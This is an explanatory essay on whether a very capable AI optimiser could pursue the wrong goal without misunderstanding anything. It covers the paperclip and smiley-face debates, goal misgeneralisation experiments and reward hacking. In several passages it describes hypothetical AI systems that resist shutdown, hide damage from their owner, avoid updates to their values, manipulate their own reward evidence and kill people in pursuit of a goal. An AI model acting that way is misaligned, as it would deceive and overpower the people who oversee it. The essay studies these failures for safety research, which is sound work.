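# Can a Very Capable Optimiser Make Simple Mistakes About the World?

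## The objection, and the places where a fault can lie

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often base arguments on short stories about a machine that is very good at achieving goals but has a bad one. In the best known, a system whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them, including people. In another, a machine meant to make people happy fills the galaxy with pictures of smiling faces. Critics have long objected that a machine clever enough to do any of this would be too clever to do it by mistake. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the kind of fault the machine has. It might hold a false belief, plan badly, or pursue something other than what its builders wanted.

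### Pinker's objection

The best-known critic of these stories is the psychologist Steven Pinker, though the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier raised a version of the objection about the smiling faces. Pinker makes the objection most fully in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He discusses the paperclips and the smiley faces, then adds a machine that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level and another that gives people intravenous dopamine to make them happy. He calls all of these stories "self-refuting" because they assume people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He says they also assume a machine that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

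The objection rests on a claim about what intelligence is. Pinker argues that engineers could not forget to install the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability is intelligence. He thinks the same of the ability to work out what a speaker means. He thinks a robot that hears an order to grab the waiter and lifts the maître d' into the air belongs in a sitcom such as *Get Smart*. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he concludes that a system that pursued one goal while "oblivious to every other goal" would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge.

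A tighter version of Pinker's objection starts from the fact that a machine has to predict people to outwit them. It has to know that they will object to being used as raw material, that they will try to switch it off, and what they will believe if it lies to them. A machine that knows this much about people also knows enough to see that whoever asked for paperclips wanted a few boxes for the office. A story in which the machine has the first kind of knowledge but lacks the second is inconsistent. This part of the objection is right, and a defence of the stories has to start by accepting it.

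The argument is still going on. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) grants that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine.

### The standard reply

In an online conversation about "the myth of AI", Pinker wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, answered him in 2014 in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. MIRI welcomed the remark because it matches what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.

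The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) links it to David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions and can never produce a passion by itself. A highly intelligent system that computes digits of π will use its intelligence to get more digits, and need not come to see that goal as silly and pursue art or human happiness instead.

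On this account, the people in the story die as part of a plan that doesn't rest on any misunderstanding. MIRI argues that if a system's goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible, its best course is to turn all available resources into computers and remove anything that might interrupt the calculation, which could include people. MIRI also makes the bolder claim that this reasoning extends to "almost any" goal. The reasoning is easiest to accept for goals that can always be achieved a little better with more resources. For other kinds of goal, MIRI refers readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

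The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Defenders of the stories usually make a stronger claim as well. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *The Problem* that an AI far beyond human ability is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject that claim, which needs its own arguments about how people make these systems.

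Pinker accepts something close to orthogonality, which makes his position harder to interpret than it first looks. His 2018 essay says both that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that balancing conflicting goals is intelligence. These statements are compatible so long as the conflicting goals all belong to the system. A system that needlessly wrecks one of its two goals is bad at achieving its goals, but a system with only one goal has nothing to balance. Not turning human beings into paperclips is a goal of ours, and by Pinker's own account, intelligence does not settle whether the machine shares it. Pinker repeats the objection almost word for word in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he credits Alan Turing with explaining one half of a mind, the computation that makes inferences, and Norbert Wiener with explaining the other, the control that serves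 goals. A machine could be superb at inference and still have its control badly set up.

Pinker's own view of intelligence creates a further difficulty for him. He describes it as "a contraption of gadgets", each good for some problems and useless for others, and he told the Harvard Gazette in *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds". His evidence was the ChatGPT of that winter, which wrote impressive prose but could not tell that a woman alive at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon was alive at noon. If minds are like that, we should expect brilliance at some tasks and stupidity at others, and it is odd to call a story self-refuting for containing both. Pinker could answer that conquering the world takes many gadgets, including one for reading people, which brings the argument back to the tighter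 version above.

### Terms, and a rule for choosing

An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to score on some objective. The objective is what the system actually pursues, which may differ from what its designers said or wanted. The specification is what the designers wrote down or trained for, such as an instruction, a reward function (a formula that awards points for results) or a set of labelled examples. The intention is what the designers wanted, including what they didn't think to say.

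The paperclip story shows why we need all of these terms. Many people read it as a story about a machine whose owners told it to make paperclips and got what they asked for, so the specification did not match the intention. According to an entry at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has since said that the original lesson was different. In his version, the builders gave the machine some other goal and it ended up pursuing paperclips anyway, so its objective did not match the specification. A better-worded instruction would help in the first case but might not in the second.

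The system's world model is its beliefs about how things are and what its actions will cause. Its capability is how well it models the world and plans, judged by its own objective. This is close to the definition of intelligence that Everitt and colleagues take from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That definition doesn't restrict what the goals are. Some critics want "intelligence" to cover more than that, which is a reason to use "capability" instead.

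Alexander (2026) answers the gadget view in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* by arguing that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that models that translate better also tend to be better at sonnets and political forecasting. He can be right about this general trend even if a very capable system is still weak in some particular area.

An ideal optimiser follows a simple rule. It picks the action *a* that maximises

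Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* if the system does *a*, and U(s) is what that outcome is worth to the system. For each action, the system multiplies the worth of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. The world model supplies P, and U is the objective. Saying that a machine "believes" or "cares about" something is shorthand for the values of P or U, respectively.

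A fault can lie in P, where the probabilities may be wrong or an outcome that matters may be missing. If the fault concerns something relevant to the system's own objective, it is an error of belief. A fault can also lie in the maximising, since no real machine can examine every action or trace all its consequences. If the beliefs are adequate but the search misses or misjudges the better action, that is an error of planning. In a mismatch of objective, P may be accurate, the search thorough, and the action the best one according to U, but U differs from what the designers intended.

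The rule doesn't include the specification or the intention. They are part of how U came to be what it is, and a system can apply the rule perfectly without consulting them. This, in brief, is the standard reply to Pinker, but it has an exception that supports him. Designers can try to build a system whose objective is to do what the speaker wants. For such a system, the speaker's wishes are facts about the world that belong in P. If the robot in *Get Smart* had that objective, then lifting the maître d' was the kind of blunder Pinker describes, and a more capable robot would make fewer of them.

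### Two ways to ignore people

The critics' word "oblivious" covers two conditions. In one, the system does not represent people at all. No two outcomes on its list differ only in what happens to people, so it has no beliefs about them to get right or wrong. In the other, the system can represent people in any amount of detail, but U does not depend on what happens to them.

A system with no representation of people and a system that represents them but gives them no weight might bulldoze the same village, but they would respond differently if the villagers tried to switch them off. The first system could neither predict the attempt nor explain it. Only the second could predict it and outwit the villagers, and it would have a reason to do so because it will score nothing once it is off. People would then matter to it as obstacles.

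*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), the second of Pinker's pieces in his exchange with Alexander, opens with a scenario that shows which condition the modern stories depend on. The scenario comes from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. An AI builds factories and solar panels around the human population for about three months, finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment", kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers. The AI has not overlooked these people, since it searches for them, and this holds even if the scenario is as far-fetched as Pinker thinks.

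### Three robots and a vase

A small example helps distinguish the kinds of fault. A household robot has to cross a room. The short route scores 10 but breaks a vase worth 50 to the owner. The long route scores 8 and breaks nothing. Counting the vase, the short route comes to 10 − 50 = −40, so the owner would much prefer the long one. Three robots take the short route anyway, each because of a different kind of fault.

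Robot A gives the vase the same value as the owner does, but it assigns only a 1% probability to the vase being in the way. Its total for the short route is 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.5, which is more than 8. Robot B correctly predicts that the short route will break the vase, but its objective has no term for vases, so its total is 10. Robot C has the vase's correct location and gives it the full value of 50, but it plans only a few steps ahead. The collision comes after its calculation stops, so its total is also 10.

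| Robot | Weight on the vase | Its total for the short route | Its total for the long route | Short route again, with correct information and enough planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 9.5 | 8 | −40 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 8 | −40 |

The owner cannot tell from the broken pieces which robot broke the vase, but can tell the robots apart by testing whether correct information or more planning would change what they do. If A is told where the vase is, it takes the long route. A does not even need to be sure, because 10 − 50p falls below 8 once the probability p exceeds 4%. C also takes the long route if it plans a few steps further ahead. Neither change makes B avoid the vase, because B already has the facts and extra planning could at most help it find a quicker way through the vase. B would change course only if U changed, though a small change would be enough. B would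 take the long route if U gave the vase any weight above 2, which is a twenty-fifth of the weight the owner gives it.

The test takes some care to apply, because A may have reasoned well. If the path is clear in 99 out of 100 rooms that look like this one, then 1% was a fair estimate and the short route was a good choice that happened to fail. An error of belief is a gap between the model and the world, and it can occur without carelessness. C is also slightly awkward, since one could say it "believes" the short route is harmless. Its error counts as one of planning because C already has every fact it needs and only has to work out what follows from them.

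B's result on the test can also be misleading. Suppose the owner switches off any robot that breaks something, and B does not know this. B then has a false belief that matters to its own score, and it will steer round the vase once someone corrects that belief. But its objective still gives the vase no weight, so B will take the short route again on a day when the owner is out and it can hide the pieces. A change in behaviour after a correction therefore shows that the system was making a mistake by its own objective, but not that it shares the owner's objective.

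Whether something counts as a mistake always depends on a standard of this sort. A misjudged the room and C misjudged its plan when judged by their own objectives, while B did nothing wrong by its own. All three failed to do what their designers intended. When a critic says that a superintelligent machine could not make such a stupid mistake, and a defender answers that it makes none, they may both be describing B, with the critic judging it by the designers' intention and the defender by its objective.

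This does not answer the other half of Pinker's objection, which is about people. Someone built B, left the vase out of its objective and set it running in a furnished room. Pinker expects engineers to test a machine before they trust it, as they do with other technology, and orthogonality gives no reason to think they won't. How much the testing would reveal depends on the room. If a vase is in the way, one trial is enough to expose the fault. In an empty room, B and a robot whose objective includes vases would both take the short route, so the trial would not reveal the fault.

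## Smiling faces: telling things apart and valuing them

The empty room has a counterpart in machine learning. When a system does well on all its training examples, nobody can tell from this which of several possible objectives it has learned. In 2006 Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a grand version of this problem, in which the examples were smiling people and included no drawing of a smile to help tell the possible objectives apart.

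### The proposal and the charge of contradiction

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed making very intelligent machines safe by giving them something like love. He did not trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that led to it and unhappiness would discourage it. In the choice rule, U would then be a recogniser trained on examples.

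Hibbard himself recognised one of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number of that sort.

Yudkowsky saw a different danger in the proposal, which he quoted as a technical failure in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if an AI with this code became powerful enough. Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction in *Reply to AIRisk*, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one.

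The two men argued on public mailing lists that June. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and tiny pictures will not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day, under the same heading, that people measure stupidity by distance from their own goals. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote. He meant that the machine contains no second mind that checks the recogniser against what Hibbard had hoped for and sends it back for repair.

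### Two ways to sort the same pictures

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in a message of 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a tiny smiley from a human smile. An ordinary neural network could too, because two pictures that differ anywhere are different strings of ones and zeros, and checking whether two strings are equal is trivial. He called this discriminating. Classifying means sorting pictures into a "plus" pile and a "minus" pile, which the trainer hopes will match their own. A machine can discriminate between two pictures using only the pictures, but to classify them as the trainer would, it also needs to know which pile each belongs in, and the pictures don't contain that information.

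His example has two datasets. In Dataset 1, the training data, the trainer has labelled three human smiles "plus" and twelve other things "minus". Dataset 2 has eighteen unlabelled items that the AI meets after it has grown into a superintelligence.

| Items | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Sorting the trainer wants | Another sorting that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3, labelled plus | 2 | plus | plus |
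| Dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12, labelled minus | 8 (no car) | minus | minus |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | none | 5 | minus | minus |
| Tiny smileys | none | 3 | minus | plus |

Suppose one learner uses the rule "a person smiling" and another uses "an upward curve below two dark spots". Both get all fifteen training items right. They also agree about the galaxies and nanofactories, which neither has seen before, so novelty alone doesn't make them disagree. They disagree only about the three smileys, and Dataset 2 doesn't determine which answer is right. That depends on what the trainer wanted the category for. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the dispute, points out that someone sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint.

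More computing power would not help the learner choose between these two rules. It lets a learner search more rules and find good ones sooner, but both of these already fit every label, so a longer search has no error left to reduce. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others that fit equally well. A preference for simple rules is common, and here it would probably favour the curve and the spots.

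Yudkowsky makes the same point with an old story about army researchers, which he says may not be true. They trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorted another 100 photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect the weather. In his message to Hibbard, Yudkowsky says that if the army had wanted a weather detector and had supplied the same photographs and labels, a network that learned to spot tanks would have seemed like the stupid one. A larger network would still have only those photographs and labels to learn from.

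The labels alone leave many possible ways to sort the pictures. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures two pixels high and two wide, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into two piles. Each new labelled picture halves the number of sortings that fit, so 64 remain after ten labels, and a single one remains only after all 16 pictures are labelled. A picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures of that size and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. *Magical Categories* concludes that learning from labels depends almost entirely on inductive bias.

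Hibbard could reasonably reply that a superintelligence would have far more to go on than fifteen labels. It would know a great deal about people, including what they mean by happiness, as current language models already do to some extent. But that knowledge belongs to the world model, P. It affects the objective only if the designers have built a route from one to the other, and the 2001 design has no such route, because the engineers fix the recogniser while the machines are still simple. The finished machine could therefore know that smileys are not happy people, predict that Hibbard would be horrified by a galaxy of them, and still get a point for each one. No contradiction follows. (Richard Loosemore, a later critic, used this exchange to ask whether such a machine would not also see that its goal was wrong.)

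The trainers would have little chance to notice in time. Yudkowsky wrote that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so it never produces one for the trainers to correct. Once it can make vast numbers of them, the reward from the smileys outweighs all the trainers' frowns.

### Whether relearning solves the problem

Hibbard had a fair grievance, though, because he had dropped hard-wired recognition two years before the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he proposed two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with agreement from the people it currently recognises as reinforcement. The other learns how to act in the world, with the happiness that the first detects as reinforcement. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 proposals. He kept the 2001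 passage because he thought it clearer to outside readers, and offered to mention the newer design in a footnote.

In his second message Hibbard asked for a better example than the smiley machine. If Yudkowsky could not prove in general that reinforcement learning leads to disaster, he should at least avoid an example that "fails for trivial reasons". Hibbard listed six conditions for a serious scenario. The AI should recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how to do so. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people, and combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change the number of people. It should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It should also model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging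 deck chairs on the Titanic and did not provide such a scenario.

Only the first condition has much to do with smileys. Yudkowsky suggested replacing its phrase "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed in his reply of 15 June that this was better. This was a larger concession than it looks, because accuracy sounds like something that comes with intelligence. The new wording simply requires the machine to group things as humans do, and whether it would do so was the point in dispute.

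That reply also contains Hibbard's best argument. People agree about most classifications, because otherwise they could not understand one another. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify things as people do if agreeing with people is what reinforces its learning. The claim depends on that condition, which engineers can at least try to meet. If a machine that meets it classifies a smiley as happiness, it has made an error of belief, much as the robot in *Get Smart* did when it misunderstood an order. People object to the first smiley, the recogniser adjusts, and a more capable machine needs fewer objections. Relearning is therefore a real answer to the scenario in Yudkowsky's chapter.

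The same difficulty applies to "agreement", which has to correspond to something the machine can detect. Yudkowsky gave the example of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Every example of agreement in training might fit both "a person who understands the question says yes" and "a voice says yes", but these rules give different results once the machine can manufacture voices. The 2004 design is especially vulnerable because the recogniser helps determine who judges it. If it classifies a trillion speakers as human, eight billion real people will have less than 1% of the votes on whether speakers are human. Hibbard could answer that real people are the only judges at the start and would reject the first speaker. That is correct if the machine asks them before it has built the rest.

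Getting the category right would not be enough either. *Magical Categories* describes a hypothetical AI that has a perfect concept of a human smile, and that wires people's faces into permanent smiles and makes copies of them. Hibbard came to accept something close to this, writing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his 2001 proposal might cause an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness. These would be real people with real smiles, so even perfect recognition of smiles would not prevent the problem.

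Hibbard's repair is to score a future world by a person's earlier values instead of their later ones. Let u(t, w) be the value that the person, as they are at time *t*, gives to a state of the world *w*. A machine that scores a future world by u(later, w) can raise its score by operating on the person until they approve of anything. To find u(earlier, w), the machine runs a model of the person as they were, lets that model explore the future world, and takes its rating between 0 and 1. Changing the later person no longer raises the score, but the score now depends entirely on the model of the earlier one.

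Such models are approximations, and Hibbard wants the agent to improve them as it learns. He sees that the agent may then calculate that it would score better by its present, imperfect values if it got rid of the updates. For example, a machine that currently counts smileys as happiness has a reason to avoid learning otherwise. The opposite danger arises if the agent cares about its score under whatever values it will have later. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how an agent that learns its utility function from evidence might influence that evidence to favour a function that is easier to satisfy. Relearning therefore protects people only while their judgement reaches the machine and the machine has neither the means nor the motive to block or replace it.

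### The coin at the end of the level

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had no experiment to cite except the doubtful tank story. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported several experiments with small neural networks that play video games from the pixels on the screen. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

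Their best-known experiment uses the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. The researchers trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent dodged the obstacles as well as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

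The reward function was correct throughout, because it gave reward only for coins. The CoinRun agent scored badly on that reward function, so its failure differs from cases in which designers reward the wrong thing and a system scores well without doing what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes goals that developers specify badly from wrong lessons that models learn in training.

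Another of the experiments is even closer to Yudkowsky's two datasets. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which exclude mazes where the line blocked its way. Both choices were consistent with its training, which never separated colour from shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general case formally. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently optimises the different one in other environments.

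Sometimes an agent learns to pursue something that was only a means to the right goal. In a game of keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let the agent open more chests. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it wasted the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

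To tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues assess whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by fixed habits of reacting to its surroundings. They tested this method on artificial paths through a grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed when it led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a familiar route.

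The CoinRun agent is harder to classify as having a mismatched objective or a false belief. Its objective may be to get points, which it wrongly believes lie to the right. The test from the vase example would be to tell the agent where the points are, but it can be told only through more training, which could change its beliefs, its objective or both. The agent is also split into an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates the reward to come, so it has no single U to inspect. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those values. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the position the critic rated highest. The experiment supports only the claim that the agent behaves as if moving right were its objective.

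CoinRun also doesn't show whether the agent recognises the coin but gives it no weight, or never learned to distinguish it. The smiley story requires a machine that clearly sees the difference.

For agents that keep a separate model of the world, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why greater capability can make things worse. Predicting the results of their actions better will reduce clumsy failures. But if the part that scores those results is biased, better predictions also make the agent more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

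### How many counterexamples it takes

The obvious remedy for the smileys is to put some in Dataset 1 and label them minus. Langosco and colleagues tried the equivalent and found that placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Later work suggests this was a fortunate case.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. They varied the share of levels in which going to the corner and going to the cheese required different behaviour. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until such levels made up about 10% of the total. The threshold was about the same in their version of keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

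They also prove that training can fail to correct the wrong goal when counterexamples are rare. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of levels that separate the two goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training only gets within some small distance ε of the best average score, so if α is no larger than ε, it can produce the corner-seeking mouse. If one level in a thousand separates the goals, for example, that mouse loses at most 0.001 points on average.

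Their remedy is to replace averaging with an adversary that keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret on a level is the best achievable score minus the agent's actual score. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret when the cheese is moved, so the adversary soon shows it more levels like that. In the corner maze, every version of this method they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The method was less reliable in keys and chests, where the best achievable score is hard to estimate, and one version did worse there than standard training.

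The guarantee from Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assumes that the agent can train in the revealing situations and that a reliable reward there favours the true goal. Hibbard and Yudkowsky would both have recognised this assumption. It is easy to satisfy when the goal is cheese. When the goal is happiness, the trainer has to think of the smiley, or have an adversary that can invent it, and then give feedback that the machine cannot fake.

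Language models can learn the same kind of shortcut. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. Further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can also make a model behave badly on many others, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this effect as related to goal misgeneralisation. The connection is looser, because the training examples in that case are themselves bad.

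Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the goals that agents carry into new situations follow any pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations, most of which the agents had never had to choose between. They scored each object using an agent's other choices, and 89.73% of the time the scores correctly predicted which object in a pair the agent would pick more often. The trainers had not asked for a preference between shape and colour, but shape usually mattered more to the agents' choices. The agent that Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem had instead followed colour, which its trainers had not asked for either.

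Some of these agents went through a second stage of training with a different target, which bears on Hibbard's hope for relearning. The second stage added to the agents' earlier goals without erasing them, even when what they had first learned to value played no part in the new task. If the old and new targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value the new target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young used a single type of network in simple mazes and trained each agent only once, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

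## Happiness by dopamine drip: whether an agent can see that its goal is wrong

A machine that fills the galaxy with smileys could know that its builders would be horrified. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that this knowledge ought to stop it. He found Hibbard's complaint about the smileys reasonable and extended it to similar stories. The story in his title comes from Gary Marcus, who wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". In a version from MIRI, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

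Loosemore assumes that the builders did their best to make the machine kind. He wrote in reply to a reader that not even trying to give it empathy would be like designing a bridge without trying to make it hold a person's weight, and a failure of that sort would not be interesting. The stories he attacks are about a machine that does something monstrous in pursuit of a benevolent goal.

### The argument from fallibility

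The argument starts from a conflict between the plan and what the machine knows. A superintelligence will have read a great deal about happiness, so it will know that people want some say in the matter and that some don't want to be as happy as possible. It can also hear everyone shouting that the drip would not make them happy.

The machine also knows that its own reasoning can fail, and Loosemore lists several reasons why. Its more abstract concepts have blurred edges, new information may overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities may be wrong. Engineers may update its reasoning engine and change its conclusions in unexpected ways. It also has to cut its searches short, and the answer can depend on where it stops.

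Now the programmers tell it that the drip plan is a clear example of such a failure. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks it can say this only if it treats its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "doctrine of logical infallibility". The doctrine allows the machine to be unsure, for example by giving a conclusion a probability of 80%. But once it has reached the conclusion, no outside evidence can make it suspect the process that led there.

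Loosemore concludes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, that the machine is no threat. The machine is committed to both "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible". If it can ignore a contradiction that large when it plans the drip, it has probably ignored others throughout its "childhood", and a machine that did so would never have become superintelligent.

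Loosemore later gave a simpler example in an online discussion. A superintelligent gardener has the goal of picking strawberries, and its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener predicts that smears of charcoal will arrive in the kitchen, and the people there are already protesting. It could switch to a safe mode if it had one. But if its designers gave it none and wired it to carry out its plans regardless, it acts as though its planner were always right, even though it understands that the planner has just got something badly wrong. He said this was all he meant by the doctrine.

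### Goal statements and weak constraints

Loosemore blames the stories on a type of design he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements made of symbols that stand for things in the world, and gives each statement a degree of truth. Its goals are statements of the same kind. One mechanism breaks a goal into smaller goals, and an expected utility function scores possible states of the world, much as U does in the choice rule.

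His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which a system's elements need not stand for anything in particular. Each element keeps adjusting its state to satisfy many weak constraints linking it to the others, until the whole system settles. The system's motives work in the same way, so a single badly worded goal statement cannot ruin everything. High dopamine might satisfy one constraint, but people's protests, their plans for next year and most of what anyone has written about a good life would all count against the drip.

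Loosemore says that there are no logical systems with human-level general intelligence, but about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, meaning people. The comparison is a little unfair because, as he admits in the longer version, nobody had built a complete artificial mind of the swarm relaxation type either. But he was right to doubt that symbolic logic would produce the first very capable machines. Today's are neural networks, which have more in common with swarm relaxation systems.

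The change of design doesn't remove the problem, though. In simple networks of this sort, where each link pulls equally on both its ends, settling lowers a single total, the weighted sum of broken constraints. The weights therefore largely determine which outcomes the network favours, much as U does. If protests have too little weight and dopamine too much, the network can settle on the drip. Spreading a goal over many constraints makes it less fragile, but someone, or some training process, still has to get the weights roughly right. In the discussion of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore conceded that he had not described swarm relaxation in enough detail to address how such a system would correct itself.

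### The genie that knows

The best-known reply predates the 2014 paper and answers an earlier form of the argument, from Loosemore's short essay "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence". Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, published the reply in 2013 as "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argues that a superintelligent genie can understand a wish better than the person who made it and still have an objective that doesn't depend on what that person meant. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finding himself in a heap of ashes. He is answering the argument that a genie too stupid to understand the wish would not be a superintelligence, while one that understood it should have been easy to make safe, since its owner only had to tell it to be friendly.

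Bensinger adds an argument about timing. The builders have to write the objective of a "seed", the simple early program that will later improve itself, without fully understanding their own values. The finished superintelligence could explain those values to them, but by then it already has an objective. He considers telling the seed to drop its first values and become friendly once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is. Someone would have to code that instruction too, with some test for friendliness, and if the test is slightly off, the machine will change itself into the wrong thing.

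Loosemore complained that this answered an argument he had not made, namely that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He had argued that the people telling these stories imagine a machine whose utility function makes it behave very incoherently in one domain, yet assume without argument that it will be brilliant in every other, including stopping people from switching it off. He thought they had to show how such a machine was possible.

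The complaint is about half right. Much of Bensinger's essay is about whether telling a machine to do what people mean could make it safe, which is a separate question from whether the drip machine is coherent. But in the passage Bensinger quotes, Loosemore does argue that a machine that fails to understand "maximize human pleasure" would also fail to understand most other subtle things. Bensinger's central point also applies to the restated argument. If the machine's objective differs from what its builders meant, its behaviour is coherent in every domain, and there is no unevenness to explain.

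### A sentence to interpret or a standard to rank by

Loosemore and his opponents use the word "goal" for different things. A goal can be a sentence that a machine has to interpret, such as "make people happy", or the standard by which the machine ranks outcomes, which is what U is. The machine's interpretation of a sentence can be false, because it is a belief about what someone meant. The standard can be cruel, silly or unwanted, but it cannot be false because it does not describe how things are.

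Suppose one machine's objective is to do whatever its builders meant by "happiness". It considers two meanings, a high level of dopamine and a life that the person would choose. The drip scores 100 if they meant dopamine and −100 if they meant a chosen life. Ordinary help, such as medicine and better jobs, scores 20 on the first meaning and 50 on the second. If *p* is the probability that they meant dopamine, the drip's expected score is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, and the expected score of ordinary help is 20p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 30p.

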